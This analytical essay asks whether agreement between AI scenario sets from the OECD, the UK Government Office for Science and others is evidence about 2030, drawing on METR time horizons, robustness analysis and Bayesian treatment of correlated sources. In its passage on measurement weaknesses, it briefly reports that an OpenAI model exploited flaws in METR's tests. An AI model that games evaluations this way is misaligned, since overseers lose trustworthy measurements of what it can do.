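# Validating AI Forecasts by Comparing Independent Scenario Sets

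## Scenario sets and what validating them could mean

A scenario set is a group of descriptions of possible futures that one institution publishes together to cover a range of outcomes. The method dates back to military planning in the 1950s. Governments, international bodies, think tanks and companies now use it for artificial intelligence, with each scenario describing how capable AI systems may become and how they may affect economies and societies.

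Two scenario sets from 2026 are very similar. In February, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four paths for AI, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In June, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers on science, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It contains five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Can we learn anything about 2030 from this similarity?

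If two teams both divide the future of AI into slower, steady and faster progress, that similarity alone is very little evidence for their forecasts. Any quantity with a trend can slow down, continue or speed up, so a team writing about rents or rainfall could use the same branches. The branches cover nearly every outcome, so both teams would be right almost whatever happens. Any evidence would have to come from similarities in more specific content, such as how far AI gets on each branch and what drives it there. The reason for the similarity also matters, because the teams may have studied the world separately or looked at the same chart.

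### Forecasts, scenarios and families

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, date or value, so it can be scored later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi gave a somewhat under 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027. In January 2028 people can check whether it did, though they may disagree about what counts as full automation.

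A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. In the GO-Science scenario "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028 because of a shortage of computing power and specialised data, a market correction temporarily slows growth, and populist parties campaign against AI. GO-Science does not claim that any of this will happen. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computer science papers, repeats an older distinction between three types of scenario. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a chosen target. The OECD and GO-Science sets are explorative.

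Scenarios from different sets form a scenario family when they share their main assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. It belongs to the same family as the OECD's "Progress Stalls". Scenarios in a family can still differ on nearly all the consequences of their shared assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, Europe gains ground as American investment dries up, while the OECD scenario leaves this open.

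Both 2026 sets call their scenarios plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling them probable. A plausible future is internally consistent and not ruled out by present evidence, but it need not be likely. GO-Science put likelihoods outside its scope. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and judged the evidence insufficient to discount any of their four scenarios. A reader who gives each OECD scenario a 25% chance can accept that judgement, and so can someone who gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, though the two would plan very differently.

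The sets also differ in subject. Capability scenarios describe what AI systems can do. The OECD's, for example, rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence. Impact scenarios describe the effects on jobs, growth and security. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with the development of workers' skills to get four versions of work in 2030.

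GO-Science does both, and its scenarios show that the two subjects are only loosely linked. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same capability score, the lowest on the scale, but job losses are limited to certain roles and sectors in "Slow Burn" and considerable in "Open Frontier". Two institutions could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about employment.

### The measurement many sets lean on

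Capability scenarios need a measure of AI progress, and many sets take theirs from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Hobbs and colleagues charted their four scenarios by software task length. GO-Science cites METR's numbers in its introduction but warns that its scenarios do not simply extrapolate them. The Centre for Future Generations uses METR's trend as background evidence. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

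The measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%) relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

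The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI works unattended, and an AI may still fail some tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about one working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

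That change affects what "progress continues" means. If the horizon now is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). A horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026 would have 49 months to grow by the end of 2030. With d = 7, it would double seven times, to about 5,100 hours, or two and a half working years. With d = 3.6, it would double between 13 and 14 times, to about half a million hours, or 250 working years. The second figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but "progress continues" means little unless a scenario set specifies which trend continues. The two 2026 sets drew on different stretches of the trend, as the OECD's evidence stops in October 2025, while GO-Science cites a horizon of 12 hours from February 2026.

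The measurement has several weak points, and long tasks are the worst. When METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was possible. Until the autumn, METR called all values above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Cheating is part of the problem. For one OpenAI model, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

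It is also unclear how well the tasks represent other work. Most have clear success criteria that a computer can check. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The November update included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, as part of this work, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

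Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks needing two to four hours of human work. That is far short of succeeding half the time on a week's work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. The title is a little unfair to METR, which has long warned against reading its horizon as a measure of ordinary jobs. The criticism applies more to anyone who converts the horizon into months of professional work.

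Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that to tell whether AI is slowing or accelerating, we need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. AI capability has no such scale, since a benchmark can show that one model beats another without showing by how much. If Lewis is right, the way the OECD and GO-Science both sort their scenarios depends partly on which measure a reader picks.

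This problem already arises in practice. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) summarises a METR finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One reader will see the start of the "accelerates" branch in these findings, while another will look at OpenAI's 46% and disagree.

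### What two sets can agree on

Agreement between scenario sets can mean that they share a range, a list of drivers, some findings or a set of probabilities. Two sets can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the others.

A scenario set's range is the spread of futures it describes. The OECD and GO-Science sets have nearly the same upper end, with AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive work. Their lower ends differ. The lowest OECD scenario has AI in 2030 at roughly the level of 2025, whereas the lowest GO-Science capability score still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

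Drivers are the factors that decide which future comes about. Scenario builders often work from critical uncertainties, the factors they judge both important and hard to predict. Two teams can both ask whether computing power, data and better algorithms will keep supporting AI progress and still expect opposite outcomes. For example, one may think data will run out, while the other thinks synthetic data will fill the gap.

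Findings are the conclusions that hold in every scenario of a set. Policymakers would most like to rely on them, so they need close checking. GO-Science lists among its key findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This is true in all five of its scenarios, but the starting point of the capability scale almost guarantees it, and it is false in the OECD's "Progress Stalls". Another key finding is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the frontier of AI development, yet many companies and countries compete there in "Open Frontier". This finding is also a judgement of likelihood, although the document gives its scenarios no likelihoods. The two sets more plausibly agree on a modest finding, that people keep finding new applications for AI even where progress at the frontier falters.

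Neither institution gave probabilities, so the two cannot agree or disagree about them. Forecasters who give probabilities can include the same possibility in their range and still disagree about how likely it is. Zvi and the AI Futures Project both take seriously the possibility that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, but Zvi puts it below even odds and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

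### Five tests

"Validating" a scenario set could refer to any of five tests, and a set can pass one and fail the next.

Internal consistency, meaning that all the parts of a scenario can be true together, is the easiest property to check without collecting new data. Passing this check shows that a scenario is possible, but not that it is likely.

To test reproducibility, researchers give a second team the same evidence and method, then compare the two sets of scenarios. If the sets are much the same, the scenarios depend little on the first team's taste, though they may still depend heavily on a mistake in the evidence. This test is of some use for AI scenario sets because GO-Science had experts vote on which scenarios to keep when it built its original set in 2023, and a different panel might have kept others.

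Independent agreement requires the second team to use its own evidence and methods. Two sources are independent to the extent that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. When independent sources converge on a specific claim, the claim becomes more credible. Where the OECD and GO-Science both rely on METR's chart, their agreement is closer to a successful reproduction than to independent agreement.

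Coverage means that what actually happens falls inside the range the set describes, which can only be checked by waiting. A pass shows that the range was wide enough, and a set that runs from a plateau to superhuman AI is unlikely to miss. GO-Science makes a miss even less likely by stating that the real future will include elements of every scenario. A coverage test that a set could fail would need boundaries fixed in advance, such as for unemployment or for the share of tasks that AI completes unaided.

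A scenario set is useful if it helps officials make better decisions than they would have made without it, whether or not any of its futures occurs. GO-Science reports that departments across the UK government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, which means checking how a policy performs in each scenario. This is evidence of demand for the scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the policies improved, which is harder to find out.

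Writers on scenarios use "robust" for success on several of these tests. They may call a claim robust if independent sources support it, a scenario set robust if it covers what happens, and a policy robust if it works in many futures. For example, a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents might well be worth having in all five GO-Science futures, which would make it a robust policy even if 2030 resembled none of them.

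## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

The modern argument about whether a claim gains credibility when independent sources support it began in population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how biologists can trust models they know to be false. A faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the answer. Biologists therefore use simplified models, but a result from such a model may come from the biology or from one of the simplifications.

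Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If all the models give similar results, the shared result, which Levins called a robust theorem, probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment and from another with a continuous range. Both models looked for the best possible population and ignored genetics, so he built a third around a single gene with two variants. It supported the same conclusion. The third model was worth building because it dropped an assumption the other two shared.

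The same article describes a case where agreement between models was misleading. The standard equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the level the environment can support. It can produce the odd result that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average. Another biologist had obtained the same result from a predator-prey model without K. Levins still rejected it as a fact about nature, because in both models a high r also makes an overgrown population crash faster, which was an unintended effect. Adding a term for outside predation, −px, to the standard equation reverses the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

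The philosopher William Wimsatt used probability to explain why agreement between methods counts as evidence. If each of n methods has a probability p of failing, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is pⁿ. Five methods that each fail 40% of the time will all fail at once about 1% of the time. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) accepts the arithmetic but points out that the methods scientists combine rarely fail independently.

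### The objection from shared assumptions

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) argued that Levins's models cannot be independent because he requires them to share a biological assumption. If that assumption is false, all the models may give the same false result, and adding another model built on it won't reveal the mistake. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models with each other involves no new observation. They concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

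Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied by narrowing the claim. He treats a robust theorem as a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result follows if the shared structure is present. Comparing models supports this conditional, but observation has to establish whether the structure is present in a particular case. For example, many predator-prey models imply that a poison that kills both species will leave more prey and fewer predators. A farmer who wants to spray an orchard still has to find out whether the pest and its predators depend on each other as the models assume.

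I think this reply works, though it concedes a lot. Lehtinen makes a similarly modest claim that robustness strengthens the indirect links between evidence and a theorem without making the theorem highly probable. Levins may not have wanted more than that. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he wasn't offering a method that would guarantee true results.

Users of a forecast want to know whether its assumptions will come true, as well as what would follow if they did. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, looked for conditions under which agreement between models would show that a prediction of future climate is probably true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. She could not establish that agreement between the climate models of the time did any of these things. There is other evidence for climate change, so her result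 is not an argument against it. But readers need to know more about the models before they can conclude from agreement that a prediction is probably right. Dethier attributes this problem to the use of agreement and expects other uses of the same models to tell us more.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach's own proposal starts from the rival explanations for a result. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The cause might have been the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, so he tried other plants. It might have been some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. The particles moved in both tests, which counted against both explanations. Much later, Einstein and the physicist Jean Perrin traced the motion to the molecules of the liquid.

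Brown's experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their set-up, so a flaw in one would have been a reason to distrust the others. Each still helped, because it could have ruled out an explanation that the earlier experiments left open. Testing one more species of pollen, by contrast, would not have helped rule out a vital force as the cause of the motion.

For Schupbach, then, a new source helps when the favoured hypothesis leads us to expect the same result again and a surviving rival leads us to expect a different one. If the result recurs, it rules out the rival, and the favoured hypothesis gains more if that rival was more probable to begin with. Suppose the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 50%, its rival 40% and everything else 10%, and the new result rules out only the rival. The favoured hypothesis then rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If the rival had started at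 5% and everything else at 45%, the same result would have raised the favoured hypothesis to just 53%.

Suppose several reports agree that AI agents will soon handle month-long projects. One possible explanation, besides the forecast being right, is that they all extrapolated METR's chart of time horizons. Another report that extrapolates the chart would not weaken this explanation, even if its authors were new. A report that reached the same conclusion from company records of completed work would count against that explanation.

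The reports could all rely on the chart and still be right. Schupbach says a rival hypothesis that is compatible with the favoured one still competes with it if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Once we know that the chart explains the agreement, the agreement is no longer a reason to believe the claim, and support for the claim depends on how good the chart is.

Schupbach intends his account to cover models as well as experiments. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the account's limits when the sources are models. There is reason to be cautious about models. Brown's minerals could have stayed still whatever he assumed about them, but a modeller who swaps one assumption for another learns whether the result depended on it and nothing about the assumptions left in place.

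### Five sources, or one source five times

To see how much agreement should move a reader, suppose for illustration that the reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true. Suppose also that a source of a certain quality asserts such a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the source asserts a true claim than a false one, is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

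Under Bayes' rule, each independent source that makes the assertion multiplies the odds by this ratio, 1.75. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. One assertion raises them to 0.75, a probability of 43%. Five independent assertions raise them to 0.43 × 1.75⁵, or about 7.0, a probability of 88%.

If the other four sources merely copied the first, they would have made the same assertion whether or not the claim was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. Sources are independent in the sense needed here if, once we fix whether the claim is true, one source's assertion doesn't make another's more likely. Good independent sources will still tend to agree, because each is more likely to assert a claim when it is true.

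In practice a reader seldom knows whether sources copied. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five are copies of one source and a 90% chance that they are fully independent. Five assertions then raise the probability of the claim to only 66%, or to only 48% if the chance of copying is 50%. The drop is large because unanimity is itself a sign of copying. Five independent sources of this quality would all assert a true claim only 17% of the time, while copies always agree. Once all five have asserted the claim, the probability that they are copies therefore rises from 10% to almost 50%.

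Agreement among four of five sources can therefore be slightly better evidence than agreement among all five, even for a reader who began with only a 10% suspicion of copying. In this simplified case, the sources are either all copies or all independent. If one of them doesn't assert the claim, they must all be independent, and the probability of the claim is 67%. Real cases are messier, since four institutions can copy each other while a fifth works alone. But some dissent can still make the remaining agreement easier to trust.

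Evidence from several instruments can confirm a hypothesis less than repeated evidence from one, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In a simplified version of their model, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise its readings are random, and 20% of them are positive. The hypothesis again starts with a 30% probability. Two positive readings from one instrument raise it to 76%, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it to 68%. A random instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second reading is also evidence that the instrument works.

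The exception probably doesn't help much with scenario sets. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the share of positives among random readings, repetition is the stronger evidence in this version only when r/(1 − r) is less than 1 − 2a, which is impossible when a is one half or more. An institution that writes scenarios without much thought will still call the usual futures possible, so its a is high. The exception also requires separate readings, and an institution that repeats its old claim in a new report hasn't taken a new reading.

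### The effective number of sources

Sources are usually only partly independent of each other. For numerical estimates, such as the year in which AI reaches a given level, a simple formula gives their combined value as evidence.

Let n sources estimate the same quantity. They have no systematic bias, each error has variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², all divided by n²:

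σ² × [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources with ρ = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
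| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each source's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the sources together are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. The variance of the average of n sources is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding sources shrinks the second term, which comes from each source's own mistakes, but not the first, which comes from the mistakes they share. At ρ = 0.6, a hundred sources are worth less than two independent ones.

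Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated such limits for sources whose errors are jointly normal and found them "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, later explained the result geometrically and wrote that another correlated expert usually adds "very little".

Two sources can have errors with a correlation of 0.6 without any contact between them. Suppose two teams each average ten equally good measurements, six of which are the same. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and by the formula the two teams are worth 1.25 teams, or 12.5 measurements. There are 14 different measurements, and someone with the raw data could weight them all equally, whereas averaging the two teams' answers gives the six shared ones double weight. *Combining Overlapping Information*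 studies this kind of dependence. When the evidence behind several reports is available, weighing that evidence makes more sense than counting the reports.

Sources that use separate data may still not be independent. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who each combine several cues into a judgement, and found that the correlation between the cues was central to the correlation between the experts. If one team looks only at benchmark scores and another only at investment in AI, their judgements will still be correlated to the extent that benchmark scores and investment are. Giving all the experts more cues also makes their judgements more alike. Broomell and Budescu cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's finding that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can be worth more than adding one with a better individual record.

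Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine predicted how many advertising pages it would sell. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.60. For economic models, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. These are correlations between judgements, but the formula needs correlations between errors, so it would be wrong to put 0.60 into it and conclude that the 13 people at *Time* were equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters. Two nearly perfect forecasters would give almost identical judgements, yet their tiny errors could be unrelated.

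We need outcomes to measure error correlations, and nobody has those for AI in 2030. Until then, we can make only a rough guess at ρ from the people, data and assumptions that AI scenario sets share. The guess matters because *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed data from structured expert judgement, in which experts estimate quantities and researchers later compare the estimates with the true values. Agreement between the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Very large percentage errors were also common enough that adding experts might not bring the average closer to the truth. The formula assumes less extreme errors, so I would use it to see how quickly extra sources can stop adding value, but I would not treat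 "1.5 sources" as a measurement.

### Sources that claim only that something is possible

Each source discussed so far has made a claim that could turn out false. The OECD and GO-Science claim only that their scenarios are plausible, which changes the likelihood ratio. An institution wants a slow-progress scenario whether or not progress is going to slow, so it must be almost equally likely to include one in either case, which puts the ratio very close to 1.

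Suppose a scenario set has a 95% chance of including a slow scenario if a slowdown will happen and a 94% chance if it won't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.01, so ten fully independent sets that all include a slow scenario would raise a reader's probability of a slowdown from 30% to only 32%. The increase is small even though the sets are independent, because each set provides almost no information about whether a slowdown will happen.

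Scenario sets designed to run from slow to fast progress agree because of that design, so their agreement is not evidence about 2030. In Schupbach's terms, the design is a rival explanation that fully accounts for the agreement. Another set with the same design can't rule it out, just as testing another species of pollen couldn't rule out a vital force. There may still be good reasons to choose a wide range. A policymaker who wants to prepare for surprises needs one, and a set that left out slow progress merely to be different would be worse.

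When sources appear to agree, it is useful to ask what disagreement would have looked like. This is an informal way to estimate how often a source would have made the claim if it were false, which was 40% in the example above. If it's hard to describe a disagreeing set that an institution might really have published, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Agreement on the division into slower, steady and faster progress is weak evidence, because it is hard to describe a set of scenarios covering a range that would not include all three. *AI 2027* leaves out the slow branch, but it is a single story and was not meant to cover a range. The OECD and GO-Science sets also share an upper end, AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work by 2030. Either team could have stopped well short of that and still had a respectable fast scenario, so the agreement suggests that neither found good enough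 reason to exclude such systems. How much this is worth depends on how hard each team looked for a reason and whether they consulted the same experts and charts. Even then, it is evidence only that such AI is possible by 2030.

The two sets do disagree at the lower end, where only the OECD allows for AI that stays near its 2025 level. This shows that institutions had some freedom in choosing their lowest scenario, so agreement on it would have been mildly informative. Some of the disagreement may only reflect the later date of the GO-Science set.

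Two teams that start from the same list of drivers can overlook the same possible future. Comparing their scenarios won't reveal the omission, because that future appears in neither set. If only one team had missed it, it would show up as an extra scenario in the other team's set. For a reader who worries about surprises, this agreement on what to leave out may matter more than the scenarios that match.

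Scenario families are better used to test claims in Weisberg's conditional form. One such claim is that if progress at the frontier falters, people will still find new applications for existing AI. Teams can test this without agreeing on whether progress will falter. They could also plausibly disagree about the claim, because a market crash might cut funding for both new applications and new models. Their agreement could therefore be some evidence for it, provided that they reached it independently.

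Some conditional claims hold in one scenario but fail in another from the same set. For example, "If AI capability stays at the lowest level, job losses will be limited" holds in GO-Science's "Slow Burn" but not in its "Open Frontier". If another institution had published only a scenario like "Slow Burn", the two institutions could have seemed to agree on the link between capability and jobs.

Even a conditional that holds in every set needs some care, because scenario writers choose some of their outcomes, whereas the conclusions of Levins's models follow mathematically from their equations. A writer who has assumed slow progress still chooses what happens to jobs, and may choose what sounds natural or what makes the scenario differ from the next one. Other teams may make the same judgement because they have read the same reports. A conditional has stronger support when the teams explain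 the mechanism and it still holds when other parts of the scenario change, such as who controls the leading models or how governments regulate them.

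## How institutions build their AI scenario sets

Before drafting any scenario, writers decide which factors matter, how many outcomes each factor can have and which combinations to drop. These decisions settle much of the set's content. Agreement between sets is not evidence about 2030 if these decisions guarantee it. The same is true of agreement on the range from slow to fast progress.

### Listing every combination

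GO-Science built its original scenarios in 2023 by morphological analysis, which means listing all combinations of outcomes on several uncertainties and removing the inconsistent ones. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team started with 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops. It grouped them into five: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. It then wrote two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, for example, the outcomes were gradual improvements to systems that wait for instructions, and an early artificial general intelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals.

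Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and eliminated combinations it found implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

The elimination is easier to follow with three uncertainties. Suppose AI is weak or strong, adoption is narrow or wide, and job losses are few or many, which gives eight combinations. The team decides that AI can't cause many job losses if it is weak or if adoption is narrow. This removes the three combinations that pair many job losses with weak AI, narrow adoption, or both, so five remain.

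Among those five, heavy job losses occur only where AI is both strong and widely used. This pattern results from two judgements the team made about pairs, so it is not a finding, even though it holds throughout the set. Another team might well reject the first judgement. The Government Office for Science in effect did so in 2026, when it combined its lowest capability score with considerable job losses in "Open Frontier".

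In the 2023 exercise, excluding one pair of outcomes removed eight of the 32 combinations, so a team that excluded only pairs needed at least three exclusions to reach 13. The method chapter gives the counts but does not list the excluded pairs. The vote to choose five of the 13 scenarios left even more to judgement, because there were 1,287 possible sets. The organisers wanted a diverse set, so the differences between the final five are partly a result of that preference.

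The clustering had already ruled out some combinations. For example, the outcome "controlled access" combines ownership by big technology companies with high computing requirements, so none of the 32 combinations has big-company ownership with low computing requirements. The team called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored detail when it wrote the narratives. For instance, the axes grouped "higher use" with positive public feeling about AI, but in one final scenario businesses deploy AI widely and face a strong public backlash.

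GO-Science also assumed that certain trends run in the background of all five scenarios. Two of these trends, that a few companies stay at or near the frontier and that AI makes existing harms worse, reappear in similar form among the key findings. They appear in every scenario only because the team assumed them.

The June 2026 update uses six uncertainties because the team separated job losses from adoption. Each uncertainty has a score from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology as before, but it describes the elimination and the vote only for the 2023 set. For the update, it describes revising the uncertainties, rewriting the evidence and scenarios, and testing them in workshops and peer review. Many of the old themes remain, so the 2023 panel's preferences may still influence the 2026 set.

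The finer scale still requires assumptions about how the uncertainties are related. The update generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it acknowledges that legal or organisational barriers could prevent this. Its two lowest-capability scenarios score 1 and 3 for adoption, and the two in the middle score 4 and 5. This assumption makes the set unlikely to include a world with very strong AI that few organisations dare to use, which would be a useful test for many policies.

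The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also used morphological analysis for the set it completed in April 2025. It began with 25 factors, kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It set aside job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI is. The UK team included job losses in 2026, so its scenarios can more easily combine the same capability with different levels of job loss.

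Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. CFG gives four examples of groups of combinations it discarded, and those exclusions alone would leave 210. It narrowed the set to about ten by grouping similar futures and asking which mattered most to policymakers. It had expected to end up with about that number because it didn't want to overwhelm readers. The size of the set is therefore weak evidence of how many distinct futures there are.

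One of CFG's rules excludes futures in which a single developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no international safety agreement exists. CFG assumed that the first two conditions couldn't both hold without an agreement, but under the definitions in its own table, they do if the front-runner is Chinese. The rule looks like a check for logical consistency, but it removes a future that some policymakers would want to consider.

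CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cause no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. If another scenario set also links open models to serious misuse, the agreement adds little evidence for that link, because CFG had removed the alternative.

### Scoring influences instead of excluding pairs

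Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in Stuttgart in the 2000s, is a more formal consistency check. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each outcome of the other factors, typically from −3 to +3. For a given combination of outcomes, one from each factor, the analyst adds up the scores for those outcomes' effects on each possible outcome. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen outcome's total is at least as high as any alternative's.

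In the three-uncertainty example, suppose the experts score weak AI −1 for promoting many job losses and strong AI +1. They score narrow adoption −2 and wide adoption +2 for the same outcome. Strong AI scores +2 for promoting wide adoption, and weak AI scores 0. The scores for few job losses and narrow adoption are the same with the signs reversed. Nothing in the example influences AI capability.

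With weak AI and wide adoption, the score for many job losses is −1 + 2 = 1 and the score for few job losses is −1. Many job losses is therefore the consistent outcome. Strong AI with narrow adoption is inconsistent whatever happens to jobs, because strong AI gives wide adoption a higher score than narrow adoption.

| AI | Adoption | Job losses | Excluding pairs | Cross-impact balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
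| Weak | Narrow | Few | Keep | Keep |
| Weak | Narrow | Many | Drop | Drop |
| Weak | Wide | Few | Keep | Drop |
| Weak | Wide | Many | Drop | Keep |
| Strong | Narrow | Few | Keep | Drop |
| Strong | Narrow | Many | Drop | Drop |
| Strong | Wide | Few | Keep | Drop |
| Strong | Wide | Many | Keep | Keep |

The two checks disagree on four of the eight combinations. Cross-impact balance keeps the combination of weak AI, wide adoption and many job losses, because the effect of adoption outweighs the effect of weak AI. It drops the combination of strong AI, wide adoption and few job losses, although the 2026 scenario "Augmented Growth" is much like it. In that scenario, law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. The example leaves out these factors, and adding them could reverse the result.

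The scores are still opinions, and small changes to them can change the result. If weak AI scored −3 instead of −1, few job losses would become the consistent outcome for weak AI with wide adoption. However, a critic can see the score, change it and repeat the calculation. The method also favours futures whose parts reinforce each other, so it may reject one that is still in transition. Neither GO-Science nor CFG reports scores of this kind.

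### Reviewing trends and asking experts

The OECD published four AI scenarios in February 2026. To develop them, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research on AI progress, interviewed nine technical experts and used foresight methods such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. They didn't derive the scenarios from a grid of combinations. An OECD expert group reviewed the drafts. The scenarios differ mainly in the speed of AI progress, so factors such as who controls AI or how governments compete over it can affect a scenario but don't define one.

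In each scenario, AI gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of the nine abilities in the OECD's capability indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. AI in late 2024, the starting point, scored 2 or 3 on every ability. Those scores stay the same in "Progress Stalls", while in "Progress Accelerates" AI scores 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues call the scenario scores hypothetical. The scores show what each scenario means on a common scale and did not come from a model.

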